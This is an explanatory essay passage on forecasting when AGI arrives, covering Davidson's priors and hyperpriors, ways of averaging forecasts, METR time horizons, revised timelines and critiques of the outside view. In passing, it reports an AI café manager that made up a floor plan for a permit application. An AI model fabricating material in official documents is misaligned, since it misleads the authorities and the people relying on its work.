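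Agreement between reference classes is weaker evidence when the classes overlap. Davidson's technologies, the conjectures and the AI goals mostly record how fast people solved hard problems over the last three centuries. If AI is about to change that speed, all three rates are wrong in the same direction. Averaging them reduces the effect of an odd choice of cases but doesn't correct an error they share. The weights are also a matter of judgment, and Kokotajlo (2021) objects in *Taboo “Outside View”* that forecasting tournaments provide no support for choosing them by intuition. One commenter on Manheim's post offered $100 to anyone who could work out how to weight reference classes rationally.

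Forecasters can also test classes on past cases. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, one participant proposed collecting every past prediction of a supposedly unprecedented event. The share that came true, and how long they took, would give an estimate even for an event about which nothing else was known. Another participant replied that if no class is immediately obvious, people can't make one up and call it an outside view.

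The proposal would at least replace taw's 0% with an actual count. The answer would still depend on whose predictions were counted, because most of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computing came true and prophecies of the end of the world did not. A good test result wouldn't guarantee accurate predictions either, since the rate at which mathematicians settled conjectures had been steady for decades before it stopped applying in 2026.

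### Using past failures to set the weights

Davidson uses the years without AGI to set part of the weighting. He gives each version of his calculation a starting weight, then revises the weights according to how well each version predicted those failures. A set of weights like this is called a *hyperprior*, and Bayes' rule gives the revision:

new weight = starting weight × chance of 70 failures ÷ sum of these products for all versions

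Suppose a forecaster can't decide whether the first-trial probability should be 1/10, 1/100 or 1/1000, and weights them equally. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of 70 failures in a row is (N − 1)/(N + 69).

| First-trial probability | Starting weight | Chance of 70 failures | Weight at the end of 2026 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 11% | 7% | 11.2% |
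| 1/100 | 33% | 59% | 36% | 5.6% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 93% | 57% | 0.9% |

The new weights give a 3.3% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, down from 5.9% with equal weights. The chance by the end of 2100 falls from 28% to 18%.

Keeping the weights equal would be inconsistent. In 1956, this forecaster would have given a 54.5% chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 and a 52.7% chance of none by the end of 2036. The difference of 1.8 percentage points is 3.3% of 54.5. Those 1956 views therefore imply a 3.3% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2036 if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2026.

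Most of the drop comes from the 1/10 hypothesis, under which 70 failures were unlikely. Davidson found that the revision makes little difference within the range he favours. With equal starting weights on 1/100 and 1/1000, it lowered his end-of-2020 forecast for 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%. The revision also makes little difference if the count starts in 2000.

The starting weights must not reflect the 70 years of failure, or those years count twice. With a hyperprior, each failure also has a larger total effect, because the failure changes both the estimate within each version and the weights between versions. A forecaster who chose the number of virtual successes to get a sensible total response to failure before adding a hyperprior should therefore increase that number.

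This method assumes that exactly one version is right. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes a 2011 paper by Monteith and colleagues, which found that averaging models by Bayes' rule often predicts worse than cruder methods, because the averaging accounts for uncertainty about which model is correct but not for the possibility that a mixture is best. The paper got better results by weighting whole combinations of models. Progress towards AGI probably depends on both researchers and computation, so this objection applies to Davidson's choice between units of effort. But a single long wait for AGI is too little data to show which mixture would be best.

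### If AGI might be impossible

A forecaster can add the hypothesis that AGI will never happen, under which all 70 failures were certain. If this hypothesis starts with 20% of the weight and the three first-trial probabilities share the other 80% equally, its weight rises to 31% by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 3.3% to 2.3%. If it starts with 10%, its weight rises to 17% and the chance falls to 2.8%.

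The same 20% rose to about 95% when the alternative was Laplace's rule. It rises much less here because 70 failures had an average probability of 54% under the other hypotheses.

Davidson also gives some extra weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, because AGI might need so many independent achievements that a century of work would have almost no chance of producing it. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that AGI is that difficult.

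### Davidson's overall estimate

Davidson's final forecast combines all these elements, with 2020 as the last year of failure:

| Input or result | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
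| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He chose the weights by intuition. The range from 1% to 18% is wide partly because the low and high cases change nearly every input in the same direction. Someone who is pessimistic about the first-trial probability could still think computation is the right measure of effort, and their estimate would fall between the two.

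With the end-of-2026 figures for researchers and computation, the central weights give about a 6% chance of AGI by 2036, and the weight on impossibility rises from 10% to about 14%. The 20% for 2100 is harder to update because it is based on the assumption that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stay constant. At the present rate of growth, spending will pass $1 billion well before 2036.

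### Averaging probabilities or odds

A hyperprior produces a weighted average of probabilities. Forecasters who combine other people's estimates often average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and, for two forecasts, taking the square root. If one person says 10% and another says 50%, the odds are 1:9 and 1:1. The combined odds are 1:3, which is 25%, whereas the average of the two probabilities is 30%. The methods diverge as one forecast approaches zero:

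| Two forecasts | Average of the probabilities | Average of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 50% and 1% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 50% and 0.1% | 25.05% | 3% |
| 50% and 0% | 25% | 0% |

Averaging probabilities makes sense when they come from rival assumptions, only one of which is right. If there is an even chance that AGI is impossible, and otherwise a 50% chance that it arrives by some date, the overall probability that it arrives by then is 25%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would wrongly give zero. Averaging odds this way is better suited to combining forecasts from people who have each considered all the evidence. Someone who says 0.1% is much more confident that AGI won't arrive by then than someone who says 1%, and averaging the probabilities almost ignores that difference.

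### Epoch AI's review of forecasts

Epoch AI used both methods in a review of influential forecasts as of around the end of 2022. Eight staff members weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially right. The models predicted either AGI or transformative AI, and their definitions varied.

| Model | View | Average weight | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
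|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors | Inside | 50% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | Outside | 28% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions, based on Hanson's growth modes | Outside | 16% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 |
| Insights, which extrapolates the number of major AI discoveries | Outside | 3% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation, which estimates when people could scan and simulate a brain | Inside | 3% | 25% | 88% | 2064 |
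| Weighted average of probabilities | | | 27% | 54% | 2089 |

The median of 2089 combines two groups of models whose forecasts hardly overlap. Using the staff's weights within each group, the outside-view models give about a 10% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2100, while the inside-view models give about 46% and 79%. The combined forecast therefore depends mainly on how much weight each group gets, and the staff disagreed widely about that. One staff member gave 83% of the weight to Cotra's model and 8% to Davidson's, which implies about a 41% chance by 2050. Another gave them 14% and 43%, which implies about 16%.

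Epoch AI also averaged the odds from five forecasts based on judgment rather than an explicit model. These came from Cotra, Karnofsky, a survey of AI researchers, the forecasting site Metaculus, and Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. Their medians ranged from 2039 to 2060, and the combined median was 2045. Epoch AI thought most of these forecasters were probably relying on recent progress in machine learning. Samotsvety's predicted dates had moved earlier since a previous forecast, largely because its members had switched from outside-view models to inside-view ones.

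## Updating the prior on deep learning progress

Outside-view forecasts for AGI by the end of 2036 mostly fall between 1% and 12%, but many people who follow AI research closely put the chance at around 50%. They have seen what deep learning can do, evidence that the prior deliberately excludes. Bayes' rule shows how strong that evidence would have to be to justify the difference.

### How strong the evidence has to be

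Davidson's calendar-year prior gives AGI a 10 in 379 chance of arriving by the end of 2036, or odds of 10 to 369. The evidence has to multiply those odds by 37 to make them even. This means AI systems like today's have to be 37 times as likely to exist if AGI arrives by the end of 2036 as if it doesn't. Someone who starts from Laplace's rule needs a ratio of only about 7.

| Prior for AGI by 2036 | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Forecast after a ratio of 5 | After a ratio of 20 | After a ratio of 100 |
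|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (first-trial probability of 1/1000) | 107 | 4% | 16% | 48% |
| 2.6% (1/300) | 37 | 12% | 35% | 73% |
| 6% (Davidson's central weights) | 16 | 24% | 56% | 86% |
| 12% (Laplace) | 7 | 41% | 74% | 93% |

To estimate the likelihood ratio, a forecaster can imagine many ways the century might go and sort them into two groups, those where AGI arrives by the end of 2036 and those where it doesn't. The forecaster then estimates the share of each group in which AI can, by 2026, prove famous conjectures and finish a day's programming work unaided. If the shares were 60% for the first group and 5% for the second (these numbers are made up), the ratio would be 12, which would raise a prior of 2.6% to about 25%.

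The forecast depends mostly on the 5%, the estimate of how often AI would look this good when AGI was still more than ten years away, so that number deserves more thought than the 60%. Raising the 60% to 90% increases the forecast only to 33%, while lowering the 5% to 2% increases it to 45%.

AI might often look this good even if AGI doesn't arrive by 2036, because those cases include every one in which it arrives in the 2040s. Davidson's prior gives AGI a 4.9% chance of arriving between 2037 and 2056, nearly twice its chance of arriving in the next ten years. Suppose AI like today's always appears by 2026 if AGI arrives by 2056, and never appears otherwise. Today's AI is then 20 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, but the probability of AGI by 2036 is still only 35%. That probability reaches 50% only if the evidence narrows the window to about 20 years, or favours the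 earlier part of a longer window.

Once someone accepts such a window, their prior hardly matters. Someone certain that AGI will arrive by the end of 2046 should put the chance that it arrives by 2036 at 51% if they started from 1/300, and at 56% if they started from Laplace's rule.

The likelihood ratio should not include evidence already used to set the prior. Someone who based the prior on growth in computation should ask how impressive today's AI is for the amount of computation behind it. A single achievement can also show up as several pieces of evidence. If AI gets better at programming, its test scores rise, sales of programming tools rise, and AI companies report that it writes more of their code. A forecaster should therefore ask how likely each new item is given those already counted. Strong sales are unsurprising once AI can do a day's programming, whether or not AGI is near,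 so they add little evidence.

### Davidson's advice on later evidence

Davidson wrote in 2021 that AI systems were not close to matching people at parenting well, running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. He thought this should lower the estimated probability of AGI in the next few years. How much lower depends on the size of the remaining gap, how fast AI is closing it, how steady the progress is, and how confident the forecaster is in these judgments.

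The simplest adjustment is to choose a year before which AGI seems out of the question and count the years up to then as failures. When Davidson ruled out AGI through 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%, mostly because there were only 11 years left, instead of 16, in which AGI could arrive.

Those five years passed without AGI, so the count of 70 failures already includes them. Someone who is now sure that AGI won't arrive before 2029 can repeat the exercise, which lowers the calendar-year forecast from 2.6% to 2.1%. The same person can still raise the forecast for the 2030s, because evidence that AGI isn't imminent may also suggest that it isn't far off.

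Davidson also recommends adjusting the estimate towards expert surveys and other forecasting methods in proportion to how much one trusts them. In 2021, the surveys and Cotra's model both gave higher probabilities than his. But AI researchers base their forecasts partly on the systems they have seen, so a forecaster who updates on those systems and then on a survey counts that evidence twice.

Forecasters can do without the prior if they can extrapolate progress towards AGI as they do with transistor counts. To do this, they need a meaningful scale, a fairly steady rate of progress and a known point on the scale that counts as AGI. The best-known candidate for such a scale is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

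### Two rising lines

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models have reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take another 6.2 doublings. Models would get there in autumn 2028 at this pace, or in mid-2030 at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

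Nobody knows what time horizon would amount to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubt that any finite horizon would be enough even to replace a company's programmers. If some finite horizon is enough, its exact length matters little, since raising it from one working year to ten adds only a year to the forecast at the current pace. Whether the trend will last matters much more, and we can't determine that from the trend itself.

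The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Many of the human times for the longest tasks are estimates. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

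The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so this affects the early part of the trend more than the recent part. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of a fixed size, as degrees Celsius are for temperature, so a straight line on a chart may not mean steady progress.

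The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines about 40 benchmarks from many fields, has the same weakness but covers more kinds of work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says the index rose steadily from 2022 to 2024 and has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year.

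### Tests and real work

Models with high scores may still be unable to do a job. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index, on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard expected of an employee. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

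Wiblin explains why software tests make AI look more capable than it is. A computer can check automatically whether a program works, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts, and they have worked harder on programming than on any other skill. METR times people who are new to the code they work on, while an employee who knew it might need only a tenth of the time. A 50% success rate is also too low to replace anyone. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with that rate always succeeds at about a third of the tasks, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest.

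Andon Labs has tested AI on much messier work by putting it in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI manager hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also made up a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin still counts this as a partial success, since most new cafés run by people close within a few years. By contrast, on a set of well-specified professional tasks, AI graders preferred the human expert's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

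Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every 3.6 months, they are a year and a half behind. The tenfold advantage of an experienced employee adds at most another year, and the two gaps overlap. Delays of this size hardly affect a forecast for 2036.

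A difference in growth rates would change the forecast a lot. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply, so the gap is widening. Four months at one company is a short record, but this is the best evidence here against an early AGI date. Wiblin could not find a test that shows whether AI is improving faster at messy tasks or at clean ones, and he thinks this is one of the most important open questions in AI forecasting.

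### Have the warning signs appeared?

Davidson points out that there would be clear signs long before people built a large civilisation on Mars. Since there are none yet, a prior over when it will be built is not much use, but one could still forecast when the signs will appear. Fallenstein and Mennen did this for AGI by predicting when researchers will know how much progress remains.

This approach lowers the near-term forecast as long as the signs are missing. Suppose clear signs always come at least five years before AGI. If none has appeared by the end of 2026, AGI can arrive by the end of 2036 only if they appear by the end of 2031. Under the continuous version of Laplace's rule, the chance that they appear by then is 5/75, or 6.7%, compared with 12.5% for AGI by the end of 2036 when the signs are ignored.

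Some plausible signs have appeared. Scientific research was on Davidson's list of things AI couldn't do in 2021, and AI now does it, at least in mathematics. AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. AI still seems some way from running a company, which was also on Davidson's list.

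The sign Fallenstein and Mennen proposed has not appeared, because researchers still disagree by decades about how much remains to be done. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in March 2026 that there were no longer strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI was not coming soon, and described forecasters as "flying blind". If he is right, forecasters can no longer lower the probability of transformative AI in the next few years merely because nothing unusual is happening.

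Some people think AGI is already here, as a piece in *Nature* argued in February. For them, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 100%. They can still forecast a more demanding milestone, such as AI that doubles the pace of science, but they would need a new first-trial probability for it instead of the 2.6%. Having reached AGI would be strong evidence that this milestone is achievable too.

### Broad forecasts and early ones

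Ord gives his own forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years. In July he told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 and he couldn't rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months.

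Ord's range is wide because well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow range must assume that most of the others are wrong, even though any of them is about as likely to be right. Most of these people also have wide ranges. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group known for forecasting early dates, had a median of 2030 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with an 80% range from 2027 to some time after 2050.

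The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year. At the start of the year, Kokotajlo's median for an *Automated Coder* was late 2029. AI reaches this milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI for programming. By April his median was mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and, impressed by a new model, had cut his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one. The August update moved the dates only slightly.

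METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much bigger change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to replace human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

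That last forecast is close to predicting AGI by Davidson's definition within about a year. His calendar-year prior gives 2027 a chance of 1 in 370, so reaching even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 369. The report is valuable evidence, but it seems unlikely to support most of an update that large. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end AI would account for a factor of only about 1.2. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could be read in several ways. When a measurement this uncertain contradicts a model, the conflict should lower confidence in the measurement as well as the model.

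Lifland and colleagues support the new dates with several simple extrapolations, most of which point to 2027 or 2028. Several of these extrapolations rely on what Anthropic reports about its own productivity or automation, so the agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Prior or evidence?

Kokotajlo's spring forecast gave a 76% chance of AGI by January 2037, while Ord's figures imply roughly 45% by the end of 2036. If both had started from a prior of 2.6%, Kokotajlo would be treating the evidence as about 120 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, and Ord as about 30 times.

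Ord and Kokotajlo could also agree completely about the evidence and still reach different forecasts. A likelihood ratio of 30 would produce both forecasts if Ord had started from a prior of 2.6% and Kokotajlo from 9.5%, and the reference classes allow either prior. Some of the difference may come from different definitions, because AI could match top experts before it doubles the pace of science.

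Some disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from how people interpret today's AI systems, not from their priors. Someone who still puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 5% must think the evidence from deep learning is fairly weak, however sceptical they were at the start. Even with a first-trial probability of 1/1000, a likelihood ratio of 30 raises the chance to 22%. To stay below 5% from that starting point, they must think AI like today's is less than six times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't.

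### Updates one can see coming

A forecaster who expects next year's models to raise their estimate should raise it now, because the current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. This also means that confirmation of something they already expected can't move their estimate far. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036 and thinks METR's trend has an 80% chance of continuing through 2027. If they would go up to 23% if the trend continues, they must be prepared to drop to 8% if it doesn't, since 0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 8% = 20%.

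Wiblin applies this rule in his review of 2026. He calls the growth in time horizons impressive but doesn't count it as a reason to expect AGI sooner, because it continued at the rate he had expected. He does count useful AI agents arriving about a year early and revenue growing faster than almost anyone predicted. Overall, the year's evidence moved his forecast about a year earlier.

The rule also means that disappointing results have to count as evidence. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been fairly good arguments for expecting a jump to eight-hour time horizons by then. Progress had instead been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no big jump. Since a jump would have been a reason to expect AGI sooner, the lack of one was a reason to expect AGI later.

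A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that a forecaster is updating too slowly, though it can also happen to someone who reasons well and is repeatedly surprised. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions, from 2027 to late 2029 and back.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, METR's figure on a new and harder set of tasks was 27 hours, close to her original forecast.

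## Objections to the outside view, and replies

A critic can accept every calculation in a forecast like Davidson's and still think the approach is a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, recommended the outside view for years before he came to doubt it. In a long summary of *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book about unusually accurate forecasters, he concluded that people should use the outside view far more than comes naturally. Two years later, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, he asked people to stop using the term.

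### What the label covers

Kokotajlo had noticed people calling many different things "the outside view", including:

- extrapolating a trend
- averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition
- shifting a forecast to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional opinion
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- stating a low prior that comes from a hunch

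He found people classifying Cotra's computation-based model as both "outside view" and "inside view". As far as he can tell, "outside view" originally meant *reference class forecasting*, which is predicting from a base rate. He guessed that by 2021 only about 20% of the term's uses involved a reference class.

The research supporting the outside view tested reference classes. It doesn't support the argument that AGI sounds weird, even when someone calls that argument an outside view. People can also wrongly cite this research to support corrections for bias that don't use data. Planners use data from past projects to correct their optimism, whereas a forecaster might add ten years to an AGI date only because AI enthusiasts tend to be excitable.

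Most of the methods for forecasting AGI from the outside fail Kokotajlo's test too:

| Method | What it is |
|---|---|
| Rates from ambitious technologies, mathematical conjectures and AI goals | Reference class forecasting |
| Hanson's growth modes; computation anchors based on brains and evolution | Analogy |
| Roodman's growth curve | Trend extrapolation |
| Laplace's rule and Lindy's law | Priors that need no similar cases |
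| Davidson's overall 8% | An average of methods, with weights chosen by intuition |

Kokotajlo cites Davidson's four reference classes as an example of proper use, which is a little generous. Kokotajlo says a reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance than an analogy does, but one of the four, developments that transformed society, has only two members. Of the classes in the table's first row, only the conjectures include more than a dozen cases, and Davidson considers them the least informative about AGI.

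A reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept using "outside view" and "inside view" because they mark a real difference between arguments based on patterns and arguments based on mechanisms. Davidson uses "outside view" in roughly that broad sense, but he names his cases and shows what he calculates from them, so readers can judge the evidence whatever he calls it.

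### A new kind of event

Someone once told Kokotajlo that because nobody has ever seen AGI take off, people have to use the outside view to understand it. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He accepts that base rates work for repetitive tasks, such as Christmas shopping. In one experiment he describes, people who planned exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only had to name a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. A forecaster can reasonably predict three days for another shopper and ignore that shopper's plan, because the new case closely resembles many that people have already observed.

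Yudkowsky objects that people use the outside view to dismiss detailed arguments even when there are no closely similar past cases. In 2008 Hanson used earlier growth modes to predict an economy that doubles every week or two. He warned readers to expect excuses for treating the next transition as an exception, and suggested that people keep taking the inside view partly to show off what they know. Yudkowsky thought this made any further argument look like vanity. The experiment on shopping plans showed that the base rate is enough to predict when shoppers will finish, but he saw no reason to think the same was true of self-improving AI.

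Hanson answered that the two views lie on a continuum. Outside views tend to group cases by surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views use less familiar concepts and longer chains of inference. He can fairly demand a track record for concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving", but the same demand applies to "growth mode", which is based on only a few past cases.

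Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, turned to forecasts of dates. The essay is a series of imagined conversations, the first with Hans Moravec, who really did predict in 1988 that AI would match people by about 2010. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10¹³ operations a second by then, which was his estimate for the brain. He was nearly right about the computers, which reached that speed in 2008. But Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge, and Moravec had no graph of either.

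Yudkowsky adds that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He thinks the brain's use of computation is an equally poor guide to when AGI will arrive, because AI systems use computation in a completely different way. He thinks people can predict that AGI will arrive eventually, since brains prove that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress, but that the date is much harder to predict. People foresaw flight and nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945.

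Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's model, the essay's main target, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He reads the model as giving a soft upper bound on when AGI arrives. If developers can afford to train AGI by a known brute-force method in some year, then by that year somebody will probably have built it, by that method or a cheaper one. An unforeseen method would only bring the date forward. The bound fails if the brute-force method doesn't work at all, which Yudkowsky thought likely and Karnofsky thought unlikely. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky says he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the model but values it anyway.

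Karnofsky also denied that resembling Moravec was a bad sign. His own median for transformative AI was about 2060, and by that standard Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, made without any roadmap, was impressively close.

The upper-bound argument doesn't help Davidson's calendar-year prior, which doesn't specify how anyone would build AGI. Davidson instead answers that he designed his method for projects without close precedents. The method also doesn't pick a date, since someone using 1/300 in 1956 would have given no single decade more than about a 3% chance of producing AGI.

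Yudkowsky's own advice is close to this. He says that people who can't find a model that makes sharper predictions should put a probability distribution on their uncertainty, and remember that it describes their own ignorance and that others may know more and be more confident. He would presumably still object to using steam engines and antibiotics to set the distribution's width. But a forecaster has to choose some width, and the history of hard research seems a better basis than nothing.

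The wave of AI proofs in 2026 favours Yudkowsky, however. Decades of settled conjectures provided a large sample, but AI was a new way of settling them that the sample didn't cover.

### Ignoring the systems themselves

A forecast can look perverse if it ignores today's AI systems, which anyone can test but Davidson's recluse never hears about. Davidson lists this omission among the weaknesses of his framework and says that for some people the excluded evidence is the most important.

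People disagree much more about the evidence than about the prior. Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities, from 1/1000 to 1/100, gives odds of AGI by 2036 that differ by a factor of about six, and under Bayes' rule, updating both ends on the same evidence leaves that factor unchanged. Starting from the 2.6% prior, reaching 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2, while reaching Kokotajlo's spring forecast takes about 120. Further work on reference classes would therefore settle only a small part of the disagreement.

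The usefulness of a starting point depends on where people would otherwise start. Karnofsky writes that Cotra's model was meant to move people who began from a prior like Davidson's or from the common feeling that AGI is nowhere close and can be ignored. Davidson's 8% estimate also challenged that feeling, without relying on claims about neural networks, but fewer people need that argument in 2026.

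A prior is still useful when the evidence is hard to interpret. For example, models do far better on software tests than at running a café. A forecaster who can't tell which result matters more, and who has no explicit prior, will usually fall back on a hunch that nobody else can examine.

### Where base rates have a good record

The best evidence for base rates comes from large construction projects. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. A planner who adds the usual overrun to a railway's budget should therefore get closer to the final cost, on average.

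Tetlock's evidence is about world politics. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, his team gave some participants less than an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparable past cases. The trained participants' errors, measured by the squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, were 6 to 11% smaller than those of untrained participants. The training also taught other techniques, so the improvement can't be attributed to base rates alone. Most of the tournament questions concerned events less than a year away. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

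Forecasters of AGI don't have hundreds of finished projects or quick results to learn from. The studies that support the outside view are good reasons to look for base rates, but they don't show that a rate based on a dozen loosely similar projects can predict an event decades away.

### Scoring the forecasts of 2020 to 2022

Forecasts from the early 2020s allow a more direct comparison between methods. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives the main results of Cotra's 2020 report. A discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quotes a forecast by MIRI researcher Nate Soares.

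| Forecaster | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Outside view | AGI: 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Cotra | Inside view | Transformative AI: 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky | Judgment, drawing on Cotra's model | Transformative AI: 50% by about 2060 |
| Soares | Judgment | AGI: about 85% by 2070 |

None of these dates has passed, so nobody can score the headline forecasts yet. Davidson's estimate fell from 8.0% to 4.6% when he ruled out AGI through 2025, which implies he had given those five years about a 3.6% chance. Cotra gave 10% to a longer period. Both therefore gave at least a 90% chance of no AGI by now, so its absence favours Davidson's forecast over Cotra's by a factor of at most 1.1.

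The inputs are easier to check. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander checks Cotra's against a report card that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she predicted that *effective computation*, which counts both extra computation and better use of it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

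Cotra based the 30% mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she spent less time on this input than on any other. Davidson used the same study to set his exchange rate between research and computation, but the correction lowers his forecast. If algorithms triple the value of computation every year, a doubling of total research is worth about ten doublings of computation instead of five. He fixed the amount of research that AGI takes, so if research is worth more computation, AGI must take more computation too. With aggressive spending, this lowers his original forecast for 2036 from 13% to 8%. Better algorithms bring Cotra's date closer because she fixed the amount of computation instead.

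Crox also put the new figures into Davidson's 2023 inside-view model, which builds on Cotra's, and its median moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough check gives a similar answer, since 23 years of growth at the 3.6-fold rate would take about 12 years at the 10.7-fold rate. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because 2030 matches what people now expect. But agreement with opinion in 2026 doesn't show that the corrected model is right, because both could be wrong.

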